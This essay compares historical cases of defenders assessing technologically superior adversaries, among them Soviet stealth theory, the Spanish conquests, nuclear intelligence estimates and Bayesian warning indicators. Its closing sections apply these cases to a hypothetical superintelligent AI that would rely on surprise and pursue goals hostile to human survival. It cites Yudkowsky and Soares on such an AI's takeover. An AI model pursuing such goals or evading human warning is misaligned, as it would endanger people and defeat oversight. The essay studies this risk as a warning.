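The Soviet Union had the theory behind stealth aircraft before the United States did. In 1962 the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a method for calculating how radio waves scatter from objects with edges. IEEE's *Physical theory of diffraction* explains that an older method accounted only for the more uniform currents that radar sets up in a surface. Ufimtsev added the irregular currents near edges and tips. According to The EurAsian Times (2026), he could publish because the work seemed to have no significant military or economic value. The US Air Force had his work translated in 1971, and engineers at the aircraft company Lockheed used it to design the F-117, which entered service in 1983.

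The basic radar equation suggests one reason the theory might have looked unimportant. A radar's detection range varies with the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross section, a measure of how much signal the aircraft sends back, so a cross section ten times smaller still leaves the radar with 56 per cent of its range. Cutting the range to a tenth requires a cross section 10,000 times smaller, and at that level even faint reflections from edges matter.

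In February 1984 the CIA's *Soviet Work on Radar Cross Section Reduction* judged from open publications that Soviet scientists understood the theory about as well as Americans did. Its analysts were nevertheless certain that the Soviets had not had a stealth programme in the 1970s. They expected the Soviet Union to treat existing aircraft with absorbent materials, which would reduce the radar cross section from the front to about a tenth. They also thought that a proper stealth programme might already be under way and "could be well along before we become aware of it".

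By then the Soviets had plenty of warning. The American defence secretary had confirmed in 1980 that the United States was working on stealth. An article in the Soviet armed forces' newspaper, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, complained that stealth might be part of an American policy of "economic attrition". A 1988 CIA memo found that 40 per cent of the references to Western press reports in Soviet writing on stealth were to the aviation journalist Bill Sweetman, and warned that the Soviets might already have a prototype. But Russia did not unveil a stealth fighter until 2009, according to The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter*, which attributes the delay partly to the collapse of the Soviet Union. The CIA was right about how well the Soviets understood the theory but overestimated how soon they could build the aircraft.

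Yugoslavia, a much weaker country than the United States, shot down an American F-117 stealth aircraft on 27 March 1999, the fourth night of NATO's air campaign against it. A Serbian battery near Belgrade hit the aircraft with an S-125, a Soviet missile that dated from the early 1960s. The battery's commander, Zoltán Dani, later said that his crew had used an old long-wave radar, switched its equipment on only briefly and moved often. Shaping an aircraft's surface does less to hide it when the radar waves are about as long as parts of the aircraft. The Americans had also been flying predictable routes, which helped the Serbs.

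The Serbs were able to shoot down a stealth aircraft without knowing how to design one, because its limits followed from physics that radar engineers everywhere knew. But NATO lost only one other piloted aircraft to enemy fire in 78 days, so the shootdown did not change the course of the campaign.

### Soviet forecasts of precision strike

Soviet planners did better with guided conventional weapons. They described the importance of these weapons before the United States had fielded them as a working system. From the 1970s they wrote about their concept of a "reconnaissance-strike complex", in which sensors would find a target far behind the front, computers would pass on its position, and a guided missile would hit it within minutes. In a May 1984 newspaper interview, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, said such weapons were bringing conventional forces closer to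 the effectiveness of nuclear ones.

The Soviets' evidence came largely from the United States. In 1978 the Pentagon began Assault Breaker, a project to find tank columns with airborne radar and attack them with missiles that released smaller guided weapons. American officials discussed it openly. The Soviets could follow the tests, they understood the physics, and they had their own theory of how armies break through a front, which the new weapons threatened to make obsolete. They could therefore predict the effect on warfare without predicting how each component would work.

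The United States never fielded Assault Breaker as a complete system, but in the 1991 war against Iraq it used an airborne radar and a missile that had grown out of the project. By then American officials had adopted the Soviet idea of a "military-technical revolution" to describe the changes their own weapons were bringing. The Soviet forecast was right about the direction of change but perhaps expected it too soon, since fewer than one in ten of the munitions that American aircraft dropped in that war were guided.

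The Soviet Union gained little from its foresight. Ogarkov wanted more investment in advanced electronics, which Soviet industry was poor at making, and he lost his post in September 1984.

### The Spanish conquests

People who worry about much more capable adversaries often point to the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca ruler, Atahualpa, in November 1532, although he had an army of tens of thousands nearby. Most of the evidence comes from the conquerors or from people who wrote decades later under Spanish rule, so the details and some of the numbers are uncertain.

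When the Spanish arrived, people in Europe and Asia had worked iron for more than 2,000 years, while Aztec and Inca soldiers fought mainly with stone, bronze and wood. Steel armour and swords let a few Spaniards survive against many opponents, and horses gave them speed and shock in open country. Without these advantages, Cortés would probably have died before finding any allies.

Cortés did find local allies. The city-state of Tlaxcala, an enemy of the Aztecs, fought the Spaniards first and then joined them. When Cortés besieged Tenochtitlan in 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards and many tens of thousands of local soldiers, so the Spaniards were probably no more than one or two percent of his army. The allies also supplied food, porters and knowledge of the country. Many of them saw the war as their own and the Spaniards as useful partners. In Peru, Pizarro arrived as a civil war between Atahualpa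 and his half-brother was ending, and peoples whom the Incas had conquered later fought on the Spanish side.

Disease did damage that neither side understood. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including Cuitláhuac, who had become ruler after the Spaniards fled the capital that summer. An epidemic may also have killed Atahualpa's father and so set off the Inca civil war, though historians disagree. The Spaniards had some immunity because smallpox was common in the population they came from, not because of their science.

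The Aztecs had some warning. Maya soldiers had driven off a Spanish expedition in 1517, and another sailed up the coast in 1518. When Cortés arrived, the Aztec ruler Moctezuma received reports and, according to Spanish accounts, paintings of the ships, horses and guns. He could learn what the weapons did from people who had seen them, but he had much less chance of learning that an epidemic would follow or that Spain could keep sending ships. An envoy of the Inca ruler Atahualpa also watched the Spaniards on the march and judged them few and beatable. Given their numbers, this was reasonable, but he probably did not know that Cortés had seized Moctezuma in his own capital 13 years earlier.

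Both peoples adapted once fighting began. The Aztecs fixed captured swords to long poles to use against horses and drove hidden stakes into the lake bed to stop Spanish boats. In 1536 Manco Inca, another of Atahualpa's half-brothers, besieged Cusco for months, and his soldiers used captured Spanish weapons and horses. The Mapuche of Chile had more time and no single ruler to capture. They killed the Spanish governor in 1553, became skilled riders and kept most of their territory for another three centuries.

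Weapons, allies and disease each made the others more effective, so the outcome can't be divided neatly between them. The conquests therefore suggest that a small group with better technology can become dangerous by exploiting existing divisions, but they are poor evidence that such a group can defeat an empire by itself.

### How the cases compare

The leads in this table are approximate because their length depends on whether one counts from a theory, a working method or a weapon in service.

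| Case | Size of lead | Trace that remained | Did the weaker side share the theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enigma | About 12 years, 1932–1944 | Captured decrypts, prisoners' reports, a pattern of losses | Yes, the mathematics, but not the method |
| DES | About 16 years, 1974–1990 | The tables themselves | Yes, the mathematics, but not the method |
| Flame | Little or none | The forged certificate | Yes |
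| Stealth | None in theory, about 26 years in aircraft | Press reports and official statements | Yes, and published it first |
| Precision strike | None in the concept, 20 years or more in working systems | Tests and open debate | Yes |
| Spanish conquests | More than 2,000 years in ironworking | Earlier expeditions, eyewitness reports | Little of the metallurgy, and neither side understood the disease |

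The length of a lead is a poor guide to how badly it surprises the other side. The Soviet Union was decades from building its own stealth fighter but knew what the Americans were doing, while Germany could have discovered Enigma's weakness at almost any time. Frowein needed only months once he was asked to attack it, and much of the Allied lead existed because few capable Germans had tried.

Sharing the underlying theory helped people understand a method once they had a reason to look for it. It was not enough for the Soviets to foresee in 1962 that an equation about edges would matter to aircraft designers, or for cryptographers to work out in 1976 which attack the tables resisted. Only the Soviet forecast of precision strike described a capability broadly correctly well before its use in war. The Soviets could make that forecast because the Americans argued about their plans in public.

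In all of these cases, both sides were human. The Germans could question Polish officers, and the Aztecs could pick up a Spanish sword and see how to use it. Biham and Shamir independently rediscovered an idea that IBM's mathematicians had already found. An AI that discovered new attacks on ciphers, as AI systems have begun to do, might have no human colleagues to question and might use ideas that people would take much longer to find.

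The comparison also leaves out any lead that is still secret. In the early 1970s, British government cryptographers invented public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Academics reinvented it within a few years, but the public did not learn of the British work until 1997.

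## How often estimates and forecasts were right

Historians chose most of the cases so far because something went memorably wrong or right. Other researchers have counted how many estimates in whole sets were right. Most of these counts concern nuclear weapons, because governments have released many of the old estimates and historians now know fairly well which countries tried to build a bomb. The estimates were right much more often than the case histories would suggest, although some of the same failures are not visible in the totals.

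### American judgements of who wanted the bomb

In seven of the years from 1957 to 1966, American intelligence agencies produced joint estimates of which countries might seek nuclear weapons. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, split these estimates into separate judgements and compared each with what the country did, usually over the next ten years. A judgement counted as right if it gave an event better than even odds and the event happened, or less than even odds and it didn't. Miller left out 54 judgements with words like "could" or "might", because hardly any outcome could contradict them. Close to 80 per cent of the remaining 199 were right.

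The judgements in that average were often wrong at first, then mostly right for a decade. Only 39 per cent were right in 1957 and 56 per cent in 1958, but 92 per cent were right in 1960. In a similar estimate from 1974, 89 per cent were right. Readers can also use the percentages in Miller's online appendix to work out how many errors were false alarms and how many were missed threats.

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
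|---|---|---|
| Testable judgements | 43 | 156 |
| Share that were right | 49% | 87% |
| Share right if analysts had always answered "no" | 58% | 64% |
| Real efforts that analysts recognised | 14 of 18 | 43 of 56 |
| False alarms where there was no effort | 18 of 25 | 8 of 100 |

In 1957 and 1958 the analysts would have done better by predicting that no country would seek nuclear weapons. In the 1960s they did much better than that rule would have. Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, since they recognised slightly more than three-quarters of the real efforts in both periods.

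Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures, and he finds several other explanations weaker. American spy satellites began flying at about the time the estimates improved, but they mostly photographed countries other than the ones where accuracy rose. President Kennedy treated the spread of nuclear weapons as a more important problem, but he took office after the jump in accuracy. The estimates didn't become vaguer either. If analysts had merely become more willing to answer "no", they would also have missed more of the real efforts. The improvement was greatest for countries that officials had marked as intelligence targets in 1958, which suggests that they had noticed where their knowledge was poor and worked to improve it.

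The effective sample is smaller than 199, because five countries account for 86 of the judgements, and analysts who were right about Japan one year were likely to be right about it the next. The score also depends on which countries count as seeking the bomb. When Miller used another scholar's list, the score fell to 75 per cent.

### Did analysts expect too much or too little?

Alexander Bollfrass, a political scientist, used archives to compare how well American, British, East German and West German intelligence tracked nuclear programmes during the Cold War. In a 2018 summary for the politics website Good Authority, he reports that American and British estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time, while East and West German estimates were wrong about half the time. He also reports that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. He treats the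 mistaken 2002 American estimate of Iraq's weapons as a major exception.

Good sources did not guarantee good estimates. East Germany's security service, the Stasi, was extremely successful at collecting information on West Germany's nuclear programme. But its analysts had to interpret that information through communist ideology, which distorted their picture of West German ambitions, according to *Blinded by Belief*, the Belfer Center's outline of a talk by Bollfrass.

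Bollfrass also found that estimates were worse for large and complex programmes. Participants in the 2010 American symposium thought such programmes were hard to keep secret. Both can be right, because it is easier to notice a large programme than to work out how far it has got. Estimates were also worse for programmes that relied heavily on imports, even though foreign purchases may reveal that a programme exists. British and American intelligence watched A. Q. Khan buy nuclear equipment abroad and still underestimated Pakistan's progress.

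Inspections seem to have improved estimates, which tended to be better where the International Atomic Energy Agency had stricter inspection rules, even if its inspectors only checked the accounts of openly declared plants. Bollfrass thinks the inspectors' presence makes secret work much harder to conceal. However, countries that accept strict inspections may have less to hide, so inspections may not explain all of the difference.

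Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the direction of error. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of their work, examined 16 of some 25 states that may have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It found that the United States had overestimated their programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right. Koch's 2010 profile of Montgomery, *Weapons grade*, puts the number of overestimates at nine out of 16.

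Montgomery and Mount scored judgements about the progress of weapons programmes too, so the two results can't be reconciled by assuming that they scored only intentions while Bollfrass scored progress. That distinction would have mattered because many countries that could build a bomb never decide to. Analysts who pay too much attention to what is technically possible will therefore predict too many nuclear powers, though they may still underestimate the countries that do try. Miller's early figures fit this pattern. In the 1950s the agencies repeatedly and wrongly expected seven countries, including Canada, Italy and Japan, to seek the bomb.

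Part of the disagreement may come from the periods the studies covered. In Miller's figures, which cover only intentions, false alarms outnumbered missed efforts 18 to 4 before 1960, but missed efforts outnumbered false alarms 13 to 8 afterwards. Bollfrass's ratio of ten to one applies only from the 1960s, whereas Montgomery and Mount began with Germany in the 1940s. Montgomery and Mount also gave one verdict per country, while Bollfrass counted individual estimates. An agency that exaggerated a country's progress in three of 20 annual reports, and was right in the rest, would count as overestimating that country under the first method but as right 85 per cent of the time under the second.

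Montgomery and Bollfrass also disagree about the facts. Montgomery counted North Korea as a case of overestimation and argued in 2010 that the evidence for a developed uranium enrichment programme there was dubious. That November, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a large hall of centrifuges. Bollfrass says American intelligence underestimated North Korea. So although the distinction between progress and intentions explains the false alarms of the 1950s quite well, it doesn't settle whether analysts usually exaggerate programmes that do exist.

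Montgomery blames existing policy for many of the overestimates. Latham, in *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting*, tested a similar idea by comparing secret American estimates of the Soviet nuclear arsenal with better figures from after the Cold War. The estimates were higher relative to those figures under more hawkish presidents, and the effect was stronger in longer-term forecasts. Latham suspects that analysts worried about their careers and leaned towards what the president already believed. The result held when he allowed for relations with Moscow, though he can't fully rule them out as the explanation. Only nine American presidents served during the Cold War, so one or two could account for much of the pattern.

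### How a high average can hide the worst misses

An agency can be right most of the time and still miss every dangerous case, because dangerous cases are rare. Suppose it has to judge 100 countries, five of which are secretly building a bomb. If it answers "no" every time, it is right about 95 countries but misses all five bomb programs. If it investigates and raises the alarm about 12 countries, four of them correctly, it is right about only 91 countries but finds four of the five programs.

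| | Always answers "no" | Raises 12 alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Secret programmes found | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| False alarms | 0 | 8 |
| Right answers out of 100 | 95 | 91 |

The agency that always answers "no" has the better average but is useless. If missing a programme does as much harm as 50 false alarms, its five misses do as much harm as 250 false alarms. The agency that investigates has one miss and eight false alarms, which together do as much harm as 58 false alarms.

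Abbot Smith, a CIA officer who helped write the National Intelligence Estimates, once tried to calculate how often they were right and gave up. Smith (1969), in *On The Accuracy Of National Intelligence Estimates*, thought a full count would cover at least 25,000 judgements. He would not have been proud even if 95 per cent proved right, because most were too easy. He compared such a score to the batting average of a professional baseball team that played against amateurs. He wrote that senior officials tended to judge all the estimates by the two or three that mattered to them.

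For many officials, one of those was the estimate of 19 September 1962 on whether the Soviet Union would put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Smith admits that it gave the "unmistakable impression" that the Soviets would probably not do so, though the text never said that this was unlikely. The Soviets were already doing it, but American intelligence found the missiles before they were ready to fire, so the government still had time to act.

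The percentage of judgements that were right does not measure how late they came. Israel is an example from Miller's own data. Nine of the 11 testable judgements about Israel were right, slightly better than the average for all countries. Yet in January 1961 an American intelligence committee had to investigate why the agencies had been so late to detect Israel's nuclear weapons programme. In the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, Bollfrass argues that earlier warning would have given governments more options for stopping the programme.

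### Forecasts of weapons and events decades ahead

Smith preferred to judge the estimates by whether they had predicted important new Soviet weapons before the weapons entered service. He thought they had predicted every one in the previous 15 to 20 years, and that when the dates were wrong, they were usually too early. Some of his examples support him. In 1959 the agencies expected a Soviet defence against ballistic missiles between 1963 and 1966, but the system around Moscow began operating in 1968.

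But two of the most important weapons he discusses came sooner than the agencies expected. In 1954 they estimated that the Soviet Union could have an intercontinental missile ready for mass production in about 1963, or in 1960 at the earliest, and the missile entered service in 1960. In March 1953 they thought the Soviets might test a hydrogen bomb by the middle of 1955. On 18 August 1953 they warned in a new estimate that a test could come at any time, but the Soviets had carried one out six days earlier. As with the first Soviet atomic bomb, the agencies foresaw the weapon but led officials to expect more time to prepare for it than they had.

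Forecasts of military technology in general have done fairly well over longer periods. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti collected forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020, including guns, missiles, unmanned systems and electronic warfare. Expert assessors gave the forecasts an average accuracy of 0.76. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), Kott and Perconti put the figure at "76% or better", depending on how accuracy is defined. They also found large differences in accuracy between forecasts about gathering and processing information and forecasts about technologies with physical effects.

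These results are encouraging for a government planning its own research. They are less useful for warning, because the forecasters were mostly describing where known technology might lead, which is easier than discovering what one rival is hiding. The average also covers only what the forecasters chose to write about, so a set of forecasts could be 76 per cent accurate and still leave out the most important weapon of 2020.

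Political forecasts over 25 years can also be better than chance if the subject changes slowly. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgement, asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to become nuclear powers within five, ten and 25 years. After the last of these periods ended in 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Specialists were more accurate than generalists about the spread of nuclear weapons but not about changes to national borders.

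The samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think. The outcome in a single country could also change the size of the specialists' advantage. That advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, presumably because the specialists had thought this more likely than the generalists did.

Tetlock and colleagues also write that people underestimate how quickly risks accumulate. If an event has the same independent chance *f* of happening each year, its chance of happening at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A rival with a 3 per cent chance of a breakthrough each year therefore has about a 53 per cent chance of at least one within 25 years. A government that considers only the next annual budget could reasonably ignore this risk every year and still probably be surprised within that period.

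### How confident officials are

An accurate estimate can still mislead if people are too sure of it. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) asked 1,894 military officers and civilian officials to judge how likely various statements were to be true. The participants came from more than 40 countries, were studying at American, Canadian, Norwegian and NATO colleges, and made 63,130 judgements. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some were about future events.

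Statements that the officials gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true only about 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. They were too confident in both directions, but more inclined to accept a false statement than to reject a true one.

Friedman scored the officials by squaring the gap between each probability they gave and the outcome, which counted as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent would score 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68 per cent of them scored worse than 0.25. They had some knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence more than cancelled this out. A randomly chosen group who spent two minutes reading about earlier participants' errors scored 0.274, against 0.291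 for those who did not. The reading helped, but the group would still have done better by answering 50 per cent every time.

Friedman accepts that the survey measured first impressions, since officials put far more work into real decisions. The choice of questions also matters, because people tend to look more overconfident on hard ones. Professional analysts with time to think are sometimes underconfident. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes that found this in 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts. The survey may therefore be a better guide to the people who receive warnings than to those who write them. An official who feels 90 per cent sure that a rival is years behind may dismiss a warning that deserves attention.

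### How often technology jumps ahead

Forecasters often extend past trends, which fails when progress suddenly speeds up. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched the history of technology for discontinuities, meaning jumps that put a technology many years ahead of its earlier trend. For example, a record that had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 in five years made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes ten events across 37 trends that clearly gave more than a century of progress at once. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the intercontinental missile. Nuclear weapons jumped about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in energy released per unit weight of explosive.

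About a third of the trends had at least one jump of this size, but the researchers had picked trends they thought likely to contain one. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) therefore treats its figures as a loose upper limit for similar technologies. On average, each trend had one such jump per thousand years. At that rate, a defender who followed 100 separate measures would see about one jump per decade. But the average includes long early periods with poor records, and most of the jumps the researchers found came after 1800.

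The size of a jump also depends on how one draws the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing at a steady percentage rate. But naval ships had been growing faster and faster, and extending that curve puts the *Great Eastern* only 11 to 13 years ahead.

Some jumps were foreseeable. A missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean unpowered for most of the way, so the first one to do it was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin. Grace points out that anyone who compared the progress of rockets with that of aircraft could have predicted this. The high-temperature superconductors of the 1980s were harder to foresee. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, and physicists thought the accepted theory ruled them out at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero.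 In 1987 researchers found one that worked at more than 90. Plotting earlier records more carefully would not have helped much, because the theory was misleading.

Grace noticed that 15 of the trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of these, a sharp change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a defender surprised by one jump should expect further rapid progress instead of a return to the old pace.

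### The adversary missing from the records

None of these studies measured how well a defender can assess an adversary with better science. The American analysts in Miller's sample were asking whether other countries would build a weapon the United States had already built. Smith's colleagues were sometimes surprised by when Soviet weapons appeared, but they knew how jet bombers, missiles and hydrogen bombs worked. Kott and Perconti's forecasters could describe the technologies they were forecasting. AI Impacts found jumps in technological progress, some of which surprised almost everyone, but it did not score anyone's predictions.

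Bollfrass found that American and British analysts did much better than German ones, which is the closest thing to a comparison. Unlike either German state, the United States and Britain had built nuclear weapons, and that practical knowledge may have helped their analysts recognise which equipment mattered and how long each stage should take. But the two countries also had larger intelligence budgets and worked closely together, and the East Germans had to contend with ideology, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference came from science. Even the German analysts could have learned the basic physics of a bomb from published work, which a defender might not be able to do if the adversary had discovered the physics first.

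## Why indicators work, and what a smarter adversary changes

The theory of warning grew out of a surprise in which both sides understood the weapons. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941 with carrier aircraft, and the United States had carriers too. American officials were also reading coded Japanese diplomatic messages. Roberta Wohlstetter, in *Pearl Harbor* (1962), explained how officials with such good information could still miss the attack. She called the clues that pointed to it "signals" and the irrelevant or misleading information around them "noise".

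### Signals and noise

The Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study* (2007) quotes Wohlstetter's judgement that "there was as much noise as there were significant sounds". Much of the noise was reasonable evidence that Japan would strike south or into Siberia, and Japan did attack Malaya and the Philippines within hours of Pearl Harbor. Different agencies held different pieces of the evidence, and security rules kept some of it from people who could have used it.

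Signals are much easier to recognise after the event. In September 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which warships were in each part of Pearl Harbor. After the attack, this looked like obvious preparation for bombing. But Japanese agents were also reporting on ships in Manila, Panama and ports on the American west coast, so an analyst who read the request at the time could have taken it for unusually thorough routine spying.

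Filtering out noise helps only people who have some idea what they are looking for. In the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, Thomas Schelling argued that the greater danger was "a poverty of expectations", meaning that officials concentrate on a few dangers that are "familiar rather than likely".

Even a trace that nobody can hide may be weak evidence. Azar Gat's *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (2024) lists 13 wars of the 20th century that began with an attempt at surprise, and finds that every attempt succeeded. In almost all of them, the defender could see forces gathering beforehand. American satellites clearly showed the Iraqi army on the border of Kuwait in 1990, but American officials thought Iraq was bluffing to win a dispute over an oil field. Governments also gather troops for exercises, or because they fear an attack.

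Gat's list includes only attacks that went ahead. An attacker who sees the defender mobilise can call off the attack, which leaves no war to count. Gat considers this objection and rejects it, but it is still a good reason not to conclude from the list that warning never works.

### Why failures continue

Richard Betts argues in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that governments cannot prevent intelligence failures by reorganising, because the evidence is ambiguous, reforms weaken over time, and leaders often dismiss correct estimates. Many remedies for one mistake encourage another. Before the Arab attack on Israel in October 1973, officials disregarded warning signs because analysts had concluded that war was unlikely. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American officials paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to analysts' conclusions. A rule to trust the analysts'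 conclusions would have helped in 1974 but done harm in 1973.

After the 1973 war, reformers in Israel proposed a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the foreign ministry and a central evaluation unit. Betts notes that each had an American equivalent, yet American intelligence had also failed to foresee the war.

Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, draws a paradox from Betts's work: accurate signals will always be somewhere in the system before a major failure, yet failures are inevitable. Investigators can easily confirm the claim about signals when they search the files already knowing what happened. The claim also comes from experience with human adversaries. If an adversary had better science, the files might contain an accurate report that nobody could recognise as a signal, even afterwards.

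Jervis describes intelligence as a game between hiders and finders in which the hiders usually have the easier job. He also argues that every warning system must trade false alarms against missed threats. He retells an apocryphal story about a British official who boasted on retiring that he had been wrong only twice in a long career of denying that a European war was coming.

How readily a warning system should raise an alarm depends on how the defender will respond. Israel's commanders thought war more likely in May 1973 than in October, according to Betts. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had been wrong in May, and found in October that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. But during that year's false alarm, the army also moved a reserve armoured brigade to a camp nearer the front. Gat credits this move, and reinforcements that raised the number of tanks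 on the Golan Heights from 77 to 177, with saving the Golan. A government can tolerate many false alarms if it responds to them with modest precautions of this kind.

### A worked example

Analysts can calculate how far a sighting should change their minds. The CIA's *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* describes a procedure in which a computer stored the current odds of a hypothesis, such as imminent war. For each new item of evidence, the analysts judged only the likelihood ratio. The computer multiplied the two:

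new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a defender thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a rival is building a new weapon. The odds are 1 to 49. The defender watches for an order of unusual magnets, which would appear 80 per cent of the time if the rival is building the weapon and 5 per cent of the time if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 5, or 16, so one sighting raises the odds to 16 to 49, a probability of about 25 per cent.

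Whole numbers help explain a result that may seem low for such a good indicator. Among 1,000 rivals like this one, 20 have the programme, and 16 of those order the magnets. The other 980 do not have it, but 49 of them also order the magnets. Of the 65 rivals that order magnets, only 16 are building the weapon. If the defender then sees a second, independent indicator of the same strength, the odds that the rival is building the weapon rise to 256 to 49, a probability of about 84 per cent.

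The absence of an indicator is also evidence, and Jervis criticises analysts for ignoring it. If the defender looks for the magnet order and does not find one, the probability that the rival has the programme falls from 2 per cent to about 0.4 per cent, because only four of the 935 rivals with no detected order have it.

Now suppose the rival hides its purchases so well that the defender would see them only 20 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio drops to 4, and one sighting raises the probability to only about 7.5 per cent. The defender now needs two independent sightings to reach the 25 per cent that one sighting used to give. Seeing nothing is also less reassuring. It lowers the probability from 2 per cent to only about 1.7 per cent, because the defender now misses 16 of the 20 real programmes.

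Defenders can offset concealment by choosing indicators with fewer innocent explanations. If only 1 per cent of innocent rivals ordered the magnets, one sighting would give a probability of about 29 per cent even with concealment, which is higher than the original indicator gave without concealment. The distilled calcium from Bitterfeld was such an indicator.

The same figures show the trade-off Jervis describes. Suppose the defender watches 1,000 rivals for two independent indicators, and no rival conceals anything. If either indicator is enough to raise the alarm, the defender finds about 19 of the 20 programmes but raises 96 false alarms. If the defender waits for both, it raises only two or three false alarms but misses about seven programmes.

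All of this depends on estimating the probabilities well. The officials surveyed in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* were badly overconfident. Analysts who were equally overconfident when they gave chances of 90 and 10 per cent would think an indicator's likelihood ratio was 9 when it was really about 1.8.

### Why related clues add little

The jump from 25 to 84 per cent requires the two indicators to be independent. Among rivals without a programme, this means those that order magnets must be no more likely than the others to show the second indicator.

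That is often untrue, because a hospital opening a scanning centre may order magnets and also hire physicists. Suppose half of the innocent organisations that order the magnets also hire physicists. If we see a buyer do both, the probability that it is building the weapon is then about 34 per cent. If innocent buyers are as likely to hire physicists as weapon builders are, the second clue doesn't change the probability.

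Clues can also be related because analysts interpret them using the same mistaken assumption, as Jones's section did when it thought the Germans fuelled their flying bombs at the launching sites. An adversary that knew which indicators the defender was watching could plant several false traces that agreed with one another. Jervis points out that merely knowing deception is possible makes accurate information less useful. The defender's best protection is separate channels of information, like the ones Jones had for the German beams.

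### What the defender has to know

The example began with a weapon the defender had already thought of. Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a guide for intelligence analysts, warns that people are rather poor at thinking of every possibility, and that an analyst who never considers the correct hypothesis cannot choose it. In the calculation, a capability missing from the list has in effect a prior probability of zero, and multiplying zero by any likelihood ratio gives zero. The defender can add "something we have not thought of" to the list with a probability of 1 per cent. But analysts cannot then estimate how likely a magnet order would be if that capability existed, because they do not know what it is.

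The defender also has to know the routes to the weapon. Suppose there is a probability *q* that the adversary has found a route the defender does not know, and that on this route the magnets appear only as often as they would anyway. The chance of seeing them if the programme exists is then

0.80 × (1 − *q*) + 0.05 × *q*

If *q* is 0.8, the result is 0.20. The indicator is then exactly as weak as it was under concealment, although the adversary has hidden nothing. Defenders can learn something about concealment from old programmes they discovered late, but they have much less evidence for estimating *q*.

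Analysts can stop looking for even a method they already know about. Before 1991 Iraq was enriching uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned as inefficient. Western analysts were watching mainly for centrifuges. Inspectors found the magnets only after the Gulf War.

The third requirement is that the defender's own science is a fair guide to the adversary's. Michael Handel, whom the National Academies committee quotes, thought that the "universal logic of science" would lead more than one side to develop any important weapon at about the same time. Physics is the same for everyone, so even a better scientist cannot build a machine that creates energy from nothing, but two sides may still discover the same thing years apart. Academic cryptographers took about 16 years to rediscover the attack that IBM had designed DES to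 resist.

The gap could matter much more if AI speeds up research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. At that pace, a defender one year behind would lack about a decade of ordinary progress.

Better science also makes it harder to judge which plans are sensible. Wirtz's *Theory of Surprise* develops Handel's idea that a risky plan can become safer because the victim thinks nobody would try it. A weak side needs surprise to attempt things it could not do against an alert opponent, and the strong side dismisses signs of the attempt as implausible. An AI with advanced knowledge but few forces would have the same incentive to rely on surprise.

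In Wirtz's cases the sceptics were often right that the plan was reckless. Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA's Board of National Estimates, said his colleagues missed the Soviet missiles in Cuba because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make such a mistake". A superior adversary's move might look like a mistake only because the defender does not understand it. Chess players face this problem when a stronger opponent gives up a piece for no obvious reason.

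### Predicting success without predicting the method

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that defenders should not expect to foresee the methods of a superintelligent AI, one that outperforms people at almost every mental task. The two researchers, who want governments to stop the development of such AI, use chess as an analogy. A person playing a much better chess program can be confident of losing without knowing how, because anyone who could predict all the program's moves could play as well as it does.

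Yudkowsky made a similar point in a 2008 essay, *Belief in Intelligence*. A visitor to an unfamiliar city may be unable to predict any of the turns a local driver will take to the airport, but can still predict that the driver will get there. The prediction depends on the driver's goal and competence. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligent AI with goals that conflicted with human survival would likewise achieve them, by means that people cannot now describe. They tell a story in which an AI kills everyone, but say the real events would be different.

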